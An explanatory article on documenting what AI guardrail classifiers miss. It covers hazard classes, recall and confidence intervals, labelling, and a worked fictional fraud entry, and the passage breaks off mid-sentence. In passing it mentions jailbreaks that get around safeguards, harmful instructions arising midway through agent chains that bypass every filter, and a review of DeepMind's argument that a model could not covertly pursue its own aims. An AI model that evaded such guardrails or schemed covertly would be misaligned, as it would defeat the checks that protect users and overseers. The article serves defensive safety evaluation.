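# Residual-risk statements for AI guardrails: recording which hazards are missed and how often

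## What is a guardrail, and what risk remains after it?

A guardrail is a filter, usually a classifier model, that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system and blocks or flags some of them. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and software agents because training alone does not reliably stop a language model from helping with a scam or encouraging someone to hurt themselves. Every guardrail lets some harmful material through, usually more of one kind than another. A residual-risk statement is a written record of what the guardrail misses. It is organized by hazard class, which is a named category of harmful content or action that the guardrail should catch. For each class, it gives what the guardrail misses, the evidence for this, what other safeguards cover the gap, and who accepted the remaining risk.

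*AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* likens guardrails to content moderation on social media and describes them as mostly keyword blocks, toxicity detectors and limits on what users may ask. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who wrote it, all work for Luminos.AI, an AI-risk vendor. Their description fits older filters better than current ones. Many guardrails are now language models trained to assess conversations. Llama Guard 4, the example used below, is a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta.

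### Where it sits and how it decides

An input guardrail checks the user's request before the main model answers, and an output guardrail checks the answer. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of such filters, makes the same distinction between input moderation and output moderation. An output guardrail can catch cases that an input guardrail misses, since an innocent-looking request can still draw a harmful reply. It may wait for the whole response or, as *SalamahBench* (2026) describes, classify each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model generates it. Checking each token is quicker, but the user may already have read part of the answer when the filter stops the rest.

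For agents, which are models that act through software tools, a tool guardrail can also check what the agent is about to do, such as cancel an order, or what the tool returned. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build agents, states that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails only on the function tools to which a developer has attached them. A harmful instruction that arises midway through the chain may therefore bypass every filter, and a filter's measured accuracy does not account for traffic that never reaches it. Human review, where the run pauses until someone approves the action, is a separate control.

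Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the prompt template for Llama Guard 4, an example of a guardrail. The template contains a list of forbidden categories, then the conversation, then an instruction to assess only the last message. The model replies "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line of category codes such as "S1,S2". Developers leave out the assistant's reply when checking a user's message, but include both when checking the reply, because the request gives the reply its context.

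The label "unsafe" is based on a numerical score. A language model gives every candidate for its next token a probability, and the model card on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains, for an earlier version, that Meta takes the probability of the first token as the score for "unsafe". The system blocks or flags a case if its score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops a message that scores 0.62 and lets through one that scores 0.41.

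Other designs give each hazard class its own score. The small classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) has seven classes, each with its own threshold, which starts at 0.5 and which operators can change without retraining the model. OpenAI's hosted moderation model scores 13 categories, according to the *OpenAI Moderation* page in the documentation for Mozilla.ai's guardrail library. The library's *Llama Guard* page specifies a verdict and category codes but no score, so developers who use Llama Guard through the library have no threshold to adjust.

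A guardrail's verdict does nothing until other software acts on it. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests filtering the content, sending the request to a reviewer or intervening with the account. OpenAI cautions that when a developer asks for moderation scores alongside a generated answer, the model still generates normally, and the developer should review the scores before showing the answer to anyone. A user can therefore still read a harmful answer that the guardrail detected.

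### What a list of hazard classes looks like

Llama Guard 4's default list has fourteen classes, each with a written definition: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and code interpreter abuse. Self-harm covers content that enables, encourages or excuses intentional self-harm, and Meta's examples are suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. Non-violent crimes is a much broader class that includes fraud, burglary, drug trafficking, unlicensed firearms and hacking.

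Developers can rewrite or replace these definitions. If they do, they should assume that performance figures for the old wording no longer apply, because the model is now classifying content against different definitions.

There is no agreed way to divide hazards into categories. The seven-class classifier merges twelve hazards from a public standard so that each class has enough training examples, while NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* supports 23 categories. *BELLS-O* rejected some existing lists as too granular, with more than fifty categories, and others as unbalanced, with several categories for cyber attacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together. Broad categories can hide weaknesses that a residual-risk statement should record. For example, a filter could score well on "non-violent crimes" by recognising burglary and hacking while missing most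 fraud.

### Counting hits and misses

Measurement terms are easiest to learn from a table of counts. In this invented example, 10,000 messages reach a guardrail, of which 100 are fraud attempts and the rest are harmless.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases in a hazard class that the guardrail catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
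- The miss rate is one minus recall, the share of harmful cases that pass: 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the guardrail wrongly blocks or flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful: 80 of 278, or about 29%.
- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that belongs to the hazard class: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

Because fraud is rare, most of the messages this guardrail flags are harmless, even though it flags only one harmless message in fifty. If the same guardrail received 5,000 fraudulent and 5,000 harmless messages, it would flag 4,000 of the fraudulent ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Its precision would then be about 98%, with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged. Precision measured on a test set where harmful examples are common is therefore a poor guide to precision on real traffic, where they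 are usually rare.

The false-positive rate also varies with the text being tested, because some harmless text looks more suspicious than the rest. Mozilla.ai's page on *Llama Guard* reports a rate of 2.8% on the XSTest test set and 12.6% on the OR-Bench test set.

Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports the same trade-off in Qwen Guard, an Alibaba model that can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". When "controversial" was counted as safe, the model's recall was about 47% and its precision 89%. When it was counted as unsafe, recall rose to 84% and precision fell to 69%. Because recall depends on the guardrail's setting, a statement that gives a recall figure without the setting is incomplete.

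### Why one overall score is not enough

Overall recall is an average of the recall in each class, weighted by how many harmful test cases each class contributes:

overall recall = Σ (share of harmful cases in class *k* × recall in class *k*)

Another invented test set has 900 cases of hate and 100 of fraud. A guardrail that catches 95% of the hate and 10% of the fraud catches 865 of the 1,000 cases, an overall recall of 86.5%. If it caught no fraud, overall recall would drop by only one percentage point, so the total doesn't show how much fraud the guardrail misses.

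Real guardrails do differ this much between classes. In tests by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an overall recall of 33%, with 82% on suicide and self-harm, 12% on profanity, and values in between on the other classes. Nearly three-quarters of the harmful test cases came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels came from an automated toxicity score, so the 33% reflects the make-up of the test as much as the model. Profanity is also not among Llama Guard's fourteen classes, so some of the misses are better described as a gap in its list of classes than as failures to detect something on it. These two problems need different remedies, but the overall recall doesn't show how much each contributes.

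Published results often don't allow this separation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes its input guardrail as a first layer that doesn't replace other safeguards. The underlying model attaches a policy category to its verdict, but the publicly reported results are reduced to safe or unsafe. The card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives accuracy and F1 for each benchmark, but not recall by hazard class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so the same score can result from different combinations of the two. A guardrail with an F1 of 0.85 could have 85% recall and 85% precision, or it could have 75% recall and 98% precision and miss a quarter of the harmful cases.

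### From a miss rate to a risk

Suppose, then, that a deployer has a sound miss rate for every class. It still does not have a measure of risk, at least as safety engineers use the word. The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards:

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
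- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.
- Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has put risk reduction measures in place.

Under these definitions, a fraudulent letter drafted by a chatbot is a hazard, and the savings a pensioner loses to it are the harm. The guardrail is one of the measures that reduce the risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) classifies it this way when applying the guide's terms to advanced AI.

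Guide 51 defines harm in mostly physical terms, but several of Llama Guard's classes, including defamation, privacy and elections, cover threats to things other than bodies, property or the environment. Feakins and colleagues observe that safety practice increasingly counts some psychological harm. OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, keeps its own lexicon because multiple definitions of "risk", "hazard" and "harm" are in use. A residual-risk statement should likewise define what it counts as harm.

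ISO/IEC breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the damage. A guardrail's miss rate covers only part of the second factor. For example, a service might handle a million messages a day with a guardrail that misses 20% of fraud (these numbers are again invented). The number of fraudulent messages that get through each day still depends on exposure. It is 2,000 if fraud makes up 1% of traffic and 20 if fraud makes up 0.01%.

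The outcome of a miss also varies. The main model may refuse a request that the input guardrail let through, or a bank may stop a fraudulent transfer. Misses differ in severity too. Twenty missed insults and twenty missed requests for help with a nerve agent look the same in a table of miss rates, although the nerve agent requests are far more dangerous.

A lack of complaints does not show that the risk is small. ISO/IEC warns that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk. This warning applies especially to guardrails, because a filter does not flag the cases it misses, and a log of blocked messages therefore omits them.

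Guide 51 also ranks ways of reducing risk, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Guards rank below design because experience has shown that even well-designed ones "can fail or be violated". By analogy, a guardrail belongs in the second category, since it doesn't change the model's own ability to produce harmful text. Under the guide, a measure against one risk should also not create another intolerable one. A self-harm filter that cuts off a person asking for help could do that, which is a reason to record false positives as well as misses.

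### What the statement is for

According to ISO/IEC, all products and systems carry some residual risk, and safety means reducing it to a tolerable level, one that is acceptable in a given context under the current values of society. Reporting that a guardrail misses some hazards is therefore not an admission of negligence. Someone must still decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Feakins and colleagues give that decision to the risk owner, the person or body answerable for accepting the risk or spending more to reduce it. The residual-risk statement gives the risk owner the evidence to decide this for each class of hazard.

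The developer of the guardrail reads the residual-risk statement to see which classes need work, and also writes much of it, since the developer usually has the test results. The deployer, the organisation that puts the guardrail into a product, knows its users, its traffic and the harm a miss would cause, which the developer does not. Burt and colleagues advise governance teams to ask what risks the guardrails do not cover, how consistent they are, what evidence shows that they work and what happens when they fail. A deployer needs to ask these questions, and will find hardly any of the answers in a vendor's page of F1 scores.

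An auditor reads the same document more skeptically, checking whether the tests behind each figure match the deployed system's setting and traffic. The auditor may also use it as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator may not read it until something has gone wrong. By then, the useful entries will be those that record who accepted the gap, when, and what they knew about it.

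## What should a residual-risk statement record?

No standards body appears to have published a format for recording what a guardrail misses, though a specialised one may exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI documentation in general varies in content and quality, and that what information people need to decide how to reduce a risk is still an open problem. It also notes that documentation doesn't reduce risk directly. A field is therefore worth filling in only if someone might act differently after reading it.

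The twelve fields proposed below are meant to meet that test. Most have precedents in hazard logs, model cards or guidance on testing safeguards.

### Forerunners

A hazard log is a safety team's running list of hazards and what is being done about each one. The log for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a British health-information standard, gives the hazards, their mitigations and a residual risk score. The *UK Core Hazard Log*, from another British health-data project, also refers to supporting evidence and records the status of each action, and a Clinical Safety Officer must approve every version. The *Risk Assessment Form* (2023) from Ireland's health service, the HSE, assigns responsibility more explicitly, with spaces for the risk owner's printed name and signature. It also records three risk ratings: before existing controls, after them, and the desired level after further action.

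Hazard logs also show why each field in a residual-risk statement needs a definition. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the consultancy Safehand, describes how organisations fill in the "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns of NHS England's template in very different ways. The underlying standard does not define "existing controls". If one hospital scores a risk without counting its existing controls and another counts them, nobody can compare the two scores.

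A model card is a developer's published account of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) give a detailed model card template with a place for known residual risks. However, they define a model as its architecture and parameters alone, which excludes guardrail classifiers that a company runs alongside its main model. They explain that there is too little literature on documenting whole systems to support a standard. A guardrail that is itself a model, such as Llama Guard, could presumably have its own card under this template, but the card would describe its weights, not how a particular deployer set it up.

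The nearest thing to a format for safeguards comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, comes with a "lightweight template" of questions, which the institute hopes will encourage standardisation. Both documents are guides to evaluating a set of safeguards against users who try to extract harmful help from a model. This is broader than recording one filter's misses for each hazard class.

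IEEE, an engineering association, is developing two related standards. It approved work on the *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* in 2023 and still lists the project as active. In February 2026 it approved work on the *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which will set requirements for chat applications. The second project excludes users who set out to commit crimes, so it would not help with a hazard class such as fraud.

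### An invented deployment

All the worked numbers below come from one invented deployment. A company runs a general-purpose chat assistant that receives 10 million messages a month, and an input guardrail checks each message before the assistant answers. The company has tested the guardrail on three hazard classes and estimated how many harmful messages in each class arrive per month.

| Hazard class (invented data) | Test cases | Caught | Recall | Harmful messages a month | Share of traffic |
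|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 400 | 372 | 93% | about 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Fraud | 300 | 213 | 71% | about 5,000 | 0.05% |
| Biological weapons | 60 | 60 | 100% | about 2 | 0.00002% |

Biological weapons have the highest recall in this table, but they also have the fewest test cases, and a single miss could do far more damage than a missed scam. The statement includes its other fields partly so that readers don't conclude from recall alone that this class needs the least attention.

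### Which system, and which hazard

The statement should start with the system and guardrail version, including which assistant and filter it covers and where the filter sits. Amironesei and Dunietz require every model card to identify its model in enough detail for readers to tell whether a given model is the one described, while their basic template makes test results optional. This priority makes sense because readers can't use a recall figure without knowing which filter produced it.

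A residual-risk statement should record which parts of the system it covers, because reviewers may not be able to tell otherwise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in the argument was the language model alone or also included its memory, tools and guardrails.

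Version numbers can also go out of date quickly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks (inputs written to get around safeguards). A recall figure measured on Monday would then describe a slightly different filter from the one in use on Tuesday. Such a developer can't run a full test after every update, so its statement should specify which updates require one.

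The statement should record the threshold in its own field because staff can change it without changing the model. If the invented company's support team raises the fraud threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to reduce complaints about blocked messages, recall will probably fall, but the statement will still show 71%. The same field should record whether the software blocks a flagged message or only logs it.

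A residual-risk statement should record the intended use, including who the users are, what they use the assistant for and which uses are out of scope. Without this, people carry figures over to settings where they don't apply. For example, a bank might put the same guardrail in front of an agent that moves money and quote the recall measured on a chat assistant. In comments on a NIST draft, CDT (2024), an American digital-rights group, asked the US AI Safety Institute to advise developers on how to tell deployers that guardrails and risk assessments may not apply downstream. DeepMind's reviewers found a similar ambiguity in the company's argument, which applied to "internal deployment". This could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

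The definition of the hazard class determines what counts as a miss. If "self-harm" means encouraging or assisting self-harm, the guardrail should let through a message from someone in distress, but if it means any sign that the user is at risk, the guardrail should catch that message. The same filter that caught 372 of 400 cases under one definition could do much better or worse under the other. DeepMind had not supplied a definition of "severe harm", so its reviewers had to write their own. They defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

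A definition can start from a usage policy. The AI Security Institute suggests turning a rule such as "users may not use the model for malicious cyber attacks" into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. It also recommends naming the threat actors the developer has in mind and stating any assumptions about them.

### Four coverage statuses

Coverage status is a new field with no clear precedent in the forerunners. It has four possible values:

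- Not covered: no class on the guardrail's list describes the hazard, and nobody designed the filter to catch it.
- Covered but untested: the list includes the hazard, but nobody has measured recall on it.
- Tested with known incomplete recall: testers found misses. In the invented deployment, this applies to self-harm, with 28 misses in 400 cases, and fraud, with 87 in 300.
- Tested with no miss found in *n* cases: testers found no misses, and the number of cases is part of the status. For biological weapons, *n* is 60.

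"No known misses" would be true of every status here except known incomplete recall. It is true even of a hazard that nobody thought of, because nobody was counting its misses. A blank cell or a bare "none" is therefore dangerous in a residual-risk statement.

Each status also calls for different work. A hazard that isn't covered needs a new class or some other protection, and collecting more test cases won't help until someone decides that the filter should catch it. A class that is covered but untested needs a test. For instance, Llama Guard 4's default list includes a defamation class, and a deployer that uses the list without testing that class should mark it as untested. For a class with known misses, the deployer has to decide whether to improve the filter, add other controls or accept the remaining risk.

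People are most likely to overrate the status "no miss found". A guardrail that misses one biological-weapons request in fifty has about a 30% chance of catching all 60 test cases (0.98^60 ≈ 0.30), so the company can't tell from a clean result whether it has that guardrail or a better one. Reporting "no miss found in 60 cases" instead of "100% recall" makes this uncertainty visible and gives a careful reader a reason to ask for a bigger or harder test.

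A guardrail may catch part of a hazard that isn't on its list, as Llama Guard 4 did with profanity in the tests by Harsh and colleagues. The status should still be "not covered", with the measured recall beside it, because nobody has committed to keeping those accidental catches in the next version. A class can also have different statuses for different parts of its traffic. If all 300 fraud test cases were in English, fraud in Spanish is covered but untested.

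### The result and the test behind it

The recall field should give the raw counts, the percentage and a confidence interval, which is the range of true recall values reasonably consistent with the test result. For fraud, the entry would be 213 of 300, or 71%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 76%. Amironesei and Dunietz treat such intervals as optional, but they note that such information helps readers judge whether a performance claim is stable enough to support a deployment decision. Residual-risk statements exist to support those decisions, which is a good reason to make the interval compulsory here.

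The statement should record the false-positive rate alongside recall, measured at the same threshold, because a guardrail that blocked every message would have perfect recall on every hazard class.

Test conditions include the language of the cases, who wrote them, whether they were single messages or long conversations, and whether the writers tried to evade the filter. Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on separate claims about such conditions: that the test requests represent what real users would ask, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the testers are on average more capable than the attackers they stand in for. Those attackers are "novices" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A recall figure from such a test would reveal little about how well the filter catches requests from a well-funded criminal group, and a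 reader would know this only from the test conditions.

The conditions should also include what counts as a catch. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, counts a guardrail as failing if the agent's final, forbidden action is allowed or insufficiently corrected. On matched harmless tasks, it counts needless blocking, rewriting or escalation as a false positive. A test that counted any flag as a catch, even if the action went ahead, would report higher recall for the same guardrail.

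Known weak spots are the kinds of case that the guardrail misses most often. In the invented fraud test, 90 of the 300 cases asked for fake invoices or false notices of changed bank details, which look like ordinary business correspondence. The guardrail caught only 39 of these (43%), compared with 174 of the other 210 (83%). A team that saw only the overall catch rate of 71% might collect more examples of every kind of scam, but with this breakdown it would start with fake invoices. Attackers could use the same information, so a company may want to restrict access to this field.

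### What remains, and who answers for it

A residual-risk statement needs ISO/IEC's broader meaning of "residual risk", so the "estimated remaining harm" field should give the expected number of misses and, as far as anyone can estimate it, what those misses lead to. The term can cause confusion because *LatentRiskBench* defines it as the fraction of risky cases that still end in a violation, which is a miss rate. By that definition, the invented company's residual risk for biological weapons is zero.

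Compensating controls are other measures that reduce the harm from cases the guardrail misses. Burt and colleagues advise legal teams to ask for clear documentation of controls beyond guardrails, so that someone can find the gaps and make up for them. The AI Security Institute's categories of safeguards can help a company check that its list is complete. System safeguards, such as refusal training, stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, stop people who might misuse the system from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time, and a company could easily forget to list them because they don't block anything themselves.

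A list of controls is weak evidence without some measure of how much each one helps. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer tests account bans separately from its other safeguards. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but they learn when they would have been banned and receive a time penalty. A second team tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer uses its results to set the size of the penalty. Few deployers will go to this much trouble, but they can at least write "not measured" next to a control whose effect they don't know, so that readers don't assume it removes the remaining risk.

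The risk owner field records a named person or body, the decision and its date. Without this field, a gap can persist because engineers assume management accepted it, while management assumes engineers fixed it. A signature, as on HSE's form, makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they didn't know about the gap.

Finally, the statement needs a date and expiry conditions. Existing forms routinely include dates, and the AI Security Institute asks for regular reassessment because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch. Sudden changes can happen before a scheduled reassessment, so the entry should also list events that end its validity early. DeepMind's reviewers similarly recommended that safety cases explain which observed behaviour would make the argument invalid. Clymer and colleagues connect the timing to how quickly a developer can respond. The developer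 in their example forecasts risk one month ahead because it expects to need up to a month to correct a problem, although they describe the month as an arbitrary placeholder.

Twelve fields for each of fourteen or more classes make a long document. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that more thorough documentation can be harder to keep current and that long documents can overwhelm readers. A company can shorten the statement by giving the version and intended use once for the whole guardrail and by writing short entries for untested classes, which have no results to report.

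### The fraud entry in full

The table below gives the fictional company's complete entry for fraud, with the precedent for each field. "Proposal" marks a field, or part of a field, that goes beyond the precedents.

| Field | Fraud entry (invented) | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| System and guardrail version | General-purpose chat assistant, release 8; input guardrail, version 3.2 | Model cards |
| Threshold | 0.5 for the fraud class; the software blocks any message that scores higher | Proposal |
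| Intended use | General chat by adult consumers; payments and other actions through software tools are out of scope | Model cards |
| Definition of the hazard class | Requests for text, plans or tools to obtain money or property by deception; excludes questions about how scams work and requests to check a suspicious message | Safeguard guidance; class-by-class wording is a proposal |
| Coverage status | Tested with known incomplete recall in English; covered but untested in other languages | Proposal |
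| Recall, interval and sample size | 213 of 300, or 71% (95% interval about 66% to 76%); false-positive rate at this threshold not yet measured | Model cards, as an option; compulsory figures for each class are a proposal |
| Test conditions | September 2026; single English messages by the company's own staff, with no attempt to evade the filter; only a blocked message counts as a catch | Model cards and safeguard guidance |
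| Known weak spots | Fake invoices and false notices of changed bank details: 39 of 90 caught | Model cards |
| Estimated remaining harm | About 1,450 fraudulent messages a month pass the guardrail (29% of 5,000); resulting losses not yet estimated | Hazard logs, as a score; the count is a proposal |
| Compensating controls | The assistant's refusal training; account suspension after repeated flags; effect on missed cases not measured for either | Hazard logs and safeguard guidance |
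| Risk owner | Head of consumer safety, who accepted the risk on 1 October 2026 on condition that an estimate of losses follows by 1 December | Hazard logs and risk forms |
| Date and expiry conditions | 1 October 2026; expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the guardrail, threshold, definition or intended use changes, or if estimated fraud exceeds 10,000 messages a month | Risk forms and safeguard guidance; the list of triggering events is a proposal |

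This entry records several gaps. The company hasn't measured its false-positive rate or the effect of its other controls, and it doesn't know how much money people lost because of the missed messages. Its tests also don't include fraudsters trying to avoid detection. The head of consumer safety has accepted the risk with these gaps written in the entry.

The company could instead have written, "The filter blocks most scams." This is true at 71% recall, but it would also be true at 51%, when about 2,450 fraudulent messages a month would get through, and at 99%, when only about 50 would. The sentence doesn't identify the filter or its threshold, or define a scam, so an auditor would have nothing to test. It would probably also stay in the documentation after an update that halved the guardrail's performance on invoices, because it sets no date or condition for review.

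## How is recall measured for one hazard class, before and after release?

The 213 catches out of 300 in the fictional company's fraud entry come from a test the company ran before release. To run such a test, a team writes down what counts as fraud, collects fraudulent messages, labels them, settles disagreements about the labels, fixes the threshold and counts how many of the messages the guardrail catches. After release, the team needs other methods because nobody labels live traffic.

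### Writing the policy and collecting cases

A hazard class definition is usually too short for labellers to work from. The company's fraud definition excludes questions about how scams work, but labellers could still disagree about a request for a realistic phishing email "for staff training". The team should write rules for such cases before it sees the guardrail's verdicts. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever reading gives the better score.

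Evaluators can also derive test cases from written rules. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance and law. They had language models with weak safety training write messages that break each rule, then produced a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For fraud, one message might request a false notice of changed bank details, and its counterpart might request a leaflet warning customers about such notices. A guardrail that flags both is probably reacting to the topic rather than to the rule violation.

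According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated messages tend to be clean and uniform in style, which inflates apparent accuracy compared with real traffic. Real messages would be better, but harmful ones are rare. Fraud makes up 0.05% of the invented company's traffic, so its staff would have to label about 600,000 random messages to find 300 fraudulent ones. For biological weapons, they would have to label about 5 million messages to find one example. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show more generally that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall to a given precision grows in inverse proportion to the class's share of the data.

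The company could take real examples from past abuse investigations instead. However, many of these investigations probably started because the guardrail flagged something, so recall measured on these cases would be higher than the guardrail's actual recall.

Test cases must also be new to the guardrail. When dividing data into training and test sets, *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps all versions of one idea together, including the harmful prompt, its harmless twin and every translation. If the harmful prompt were in the training set and its twin in the test set, the guardrail could score well by recognising the topic. A deployer that buys a guardrail often can't check its training data, so it has good reason to write private test cases instead of relying on public benchmarks.

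### Labelling and settling disagreements

Ideally, at least two people label each case independently, without seeing the guardrail's output, and a third person settles disagreements. This is expensive for large test sets, so some teams use language models for the easier cases. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three models from different companies label 32,460 conversations as safe or unsafe and name the hazard classes involved. They accepted the 20,133 cases in which all three labels matched on both points. Human judges decided the other 12,327, or 38%.

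In this process, people review the cases where the three models disagree, but all three can make the same mistake. A team that uses this method should also have people label a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

Teams can also audit the labels afterwards. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image guardrails, reviewers saw each image with its policy and label, and rejected the label if the policy didn't support it or the case was too ambiguous. They accepted 95% of labels. People who answered without seeing the labels were right only 88% to 90% of the time. Some of these people probably made mistakes, but reviewers may also accept labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that labellers working independently would agree.

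Ambiguous cases should usually stay in the results. Dropping every message that the labellers disagreed on removes many of the hardest cases and raises measured recall. The team can report recall with and without these messages.

Label errors can raise or lower measured recall. After reviewing its model's failures, *HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that the benchmarks had mislabelled as harmful. This may be correct, but correcting labels among the misses alone can only raise recall. The correction also has to cover harmless prompts that were labelled harmful and that the guardrail flagged, as well as harmful prompts that were labelled harmless.

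Suppose we change the invented fraud test so that 30 of the 300 "fraud" cases are really harmless, and the guardrail passed 27 of them and flagged 3. Another 20 real frauds are mislabeled as harmless, and the guardrail flagged 5 of those. A team that reviews only the misses removes the 27 harmless cases and reports recall of 213 out of 273, or 78%. If the team reviews every message instead, recall is 215 out of 290, or 74%.

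### When the test and the guardrail follow different policies

A label can be correct under one policy and wrong under another. *CourtGuard* (2026) checks labels from several benchmarks against a common policy and changes some of them, but cautions that a changed label doesn't mean the original benchmark was wrong. The benchmarks define harm differently and sometimes label different things, such as a prompt alone or a prompt with its answer.

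The labelling standard can affect recall more than chance does. Where cases had an automated toxicity score, Harsh and colleagues labelled them unsafe if the score was above 0.5. When they raised this cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92%, although its verdicts did not change. The higher cut-off left mainly blatant examples in the unsafe group, and those are easier to catch.

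A residual-risk statement should count misses under the deployer's own policy. If the deployer treats fake customer reviews as fraud and the guardrail's developer does not, a fake review that passes the guardrail is still a miss. The deployer should relabel any public benchmark under its own definition before using it. If the guardrail accepts a written policy, the deployer should give it the same definition that the labellers used.

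### Fixing the threshold and counting

The team should choose the threshold on a separate set of cases and keep it fixed during the test. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, sets a threshold for each label using data held out from training. If the invented company tried ten thresholds on its 300 fraud cases and reported the best result, some of the apparent improvement would come from quirks of those cases.

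Next, the team has to decide whether a flag under the wrong class counts as a catch. Suppose the guardrail flagged 372 of the 400 self-harm messages, but put 32 of those under violence. Recall is 93% if any flag counts, and 85% (340 of 400) if only a self-harm flag counts. If the software blocks every flagged message the same way, 93% is the relevant figure. If a self-harm flag brings up a crisis helpline and a violence flag brings up a warning, 85% is more useful, because the senders of those 32 messages would get the warning instead of the helpline.

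The difference between detecting unsafe content and naming its class can be much larger. On the conversations that Mo and colleagues labelled, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80% for detecting unsafe content but an average F1 of 27% for naming the right classes. F1 combines recall and precision, so neither score measures recall alone. The guardrail hadn't been trained on the benchmark's 15 classes, and training it on them raised the F1 for naming classes to 71%. Over a third of the unsafe conversations belonged to more than one class, so the team measuring recall also needs a rule for scoring a guardrail that names only one of two correct classes.

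A team also has to choose what to count. If the guardrail blocks a fraudster's first message but lets a reworded version through, it has caught one of two messages and failed to stop the fraudster. The invented figures count messages, and a statement should specify the unit it counts.

### How precise is the recall figure?

Another 300 fraud cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different recall, so the statement includes a confidence interval. The simplest formula puts an equal margin on either side of the measured recall, but it works badly near 0% and 100%. If the guardrail catches 60 of 60 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 60 cases can't prove that the guardrail never misses.

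The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, behaves better. If p is the measured recall, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Invented test | Caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 372 of 400 | 93% | about 90% to 95% |
| Fraud, all cases | 213 of 300 | 71% | about 66% to 76% |
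| Fraud, fake invoices and bank notices only | 39 of 90 | 43% | about 34% to 54% |

The interval for fake invoices and bank notices is about twice as wide as the one for all fraud because it is based on fewer cases. It still lies well below the overall recall, so the lower recall is unlikely to be due to chance. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases, so the company would need roughly 1,200 fraud cases to estimate its fraud recall to within about 2.5 percentage points.

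Published recall figures also need intervals. Harsh and colleagues measured 82% recall on self-harm for Llama Guard 4 using 173 cases, which gives an interval of about 75% to 87%.

These intervals account only for chance in which cases ended up in the test. Wrong labels, a mismatched policy or unrealistic messages can put the true recall outside the interval, and adding more cases of the same kind won't correct those errors.

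### What zero misses can show

The biological-weapons test had no misses in 60 cases. Suppose the guardrail's true miss rate is m. It catches any one case with probability 1 − m, and all 60 with probability (1 − m)^60 if the cases are independent. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

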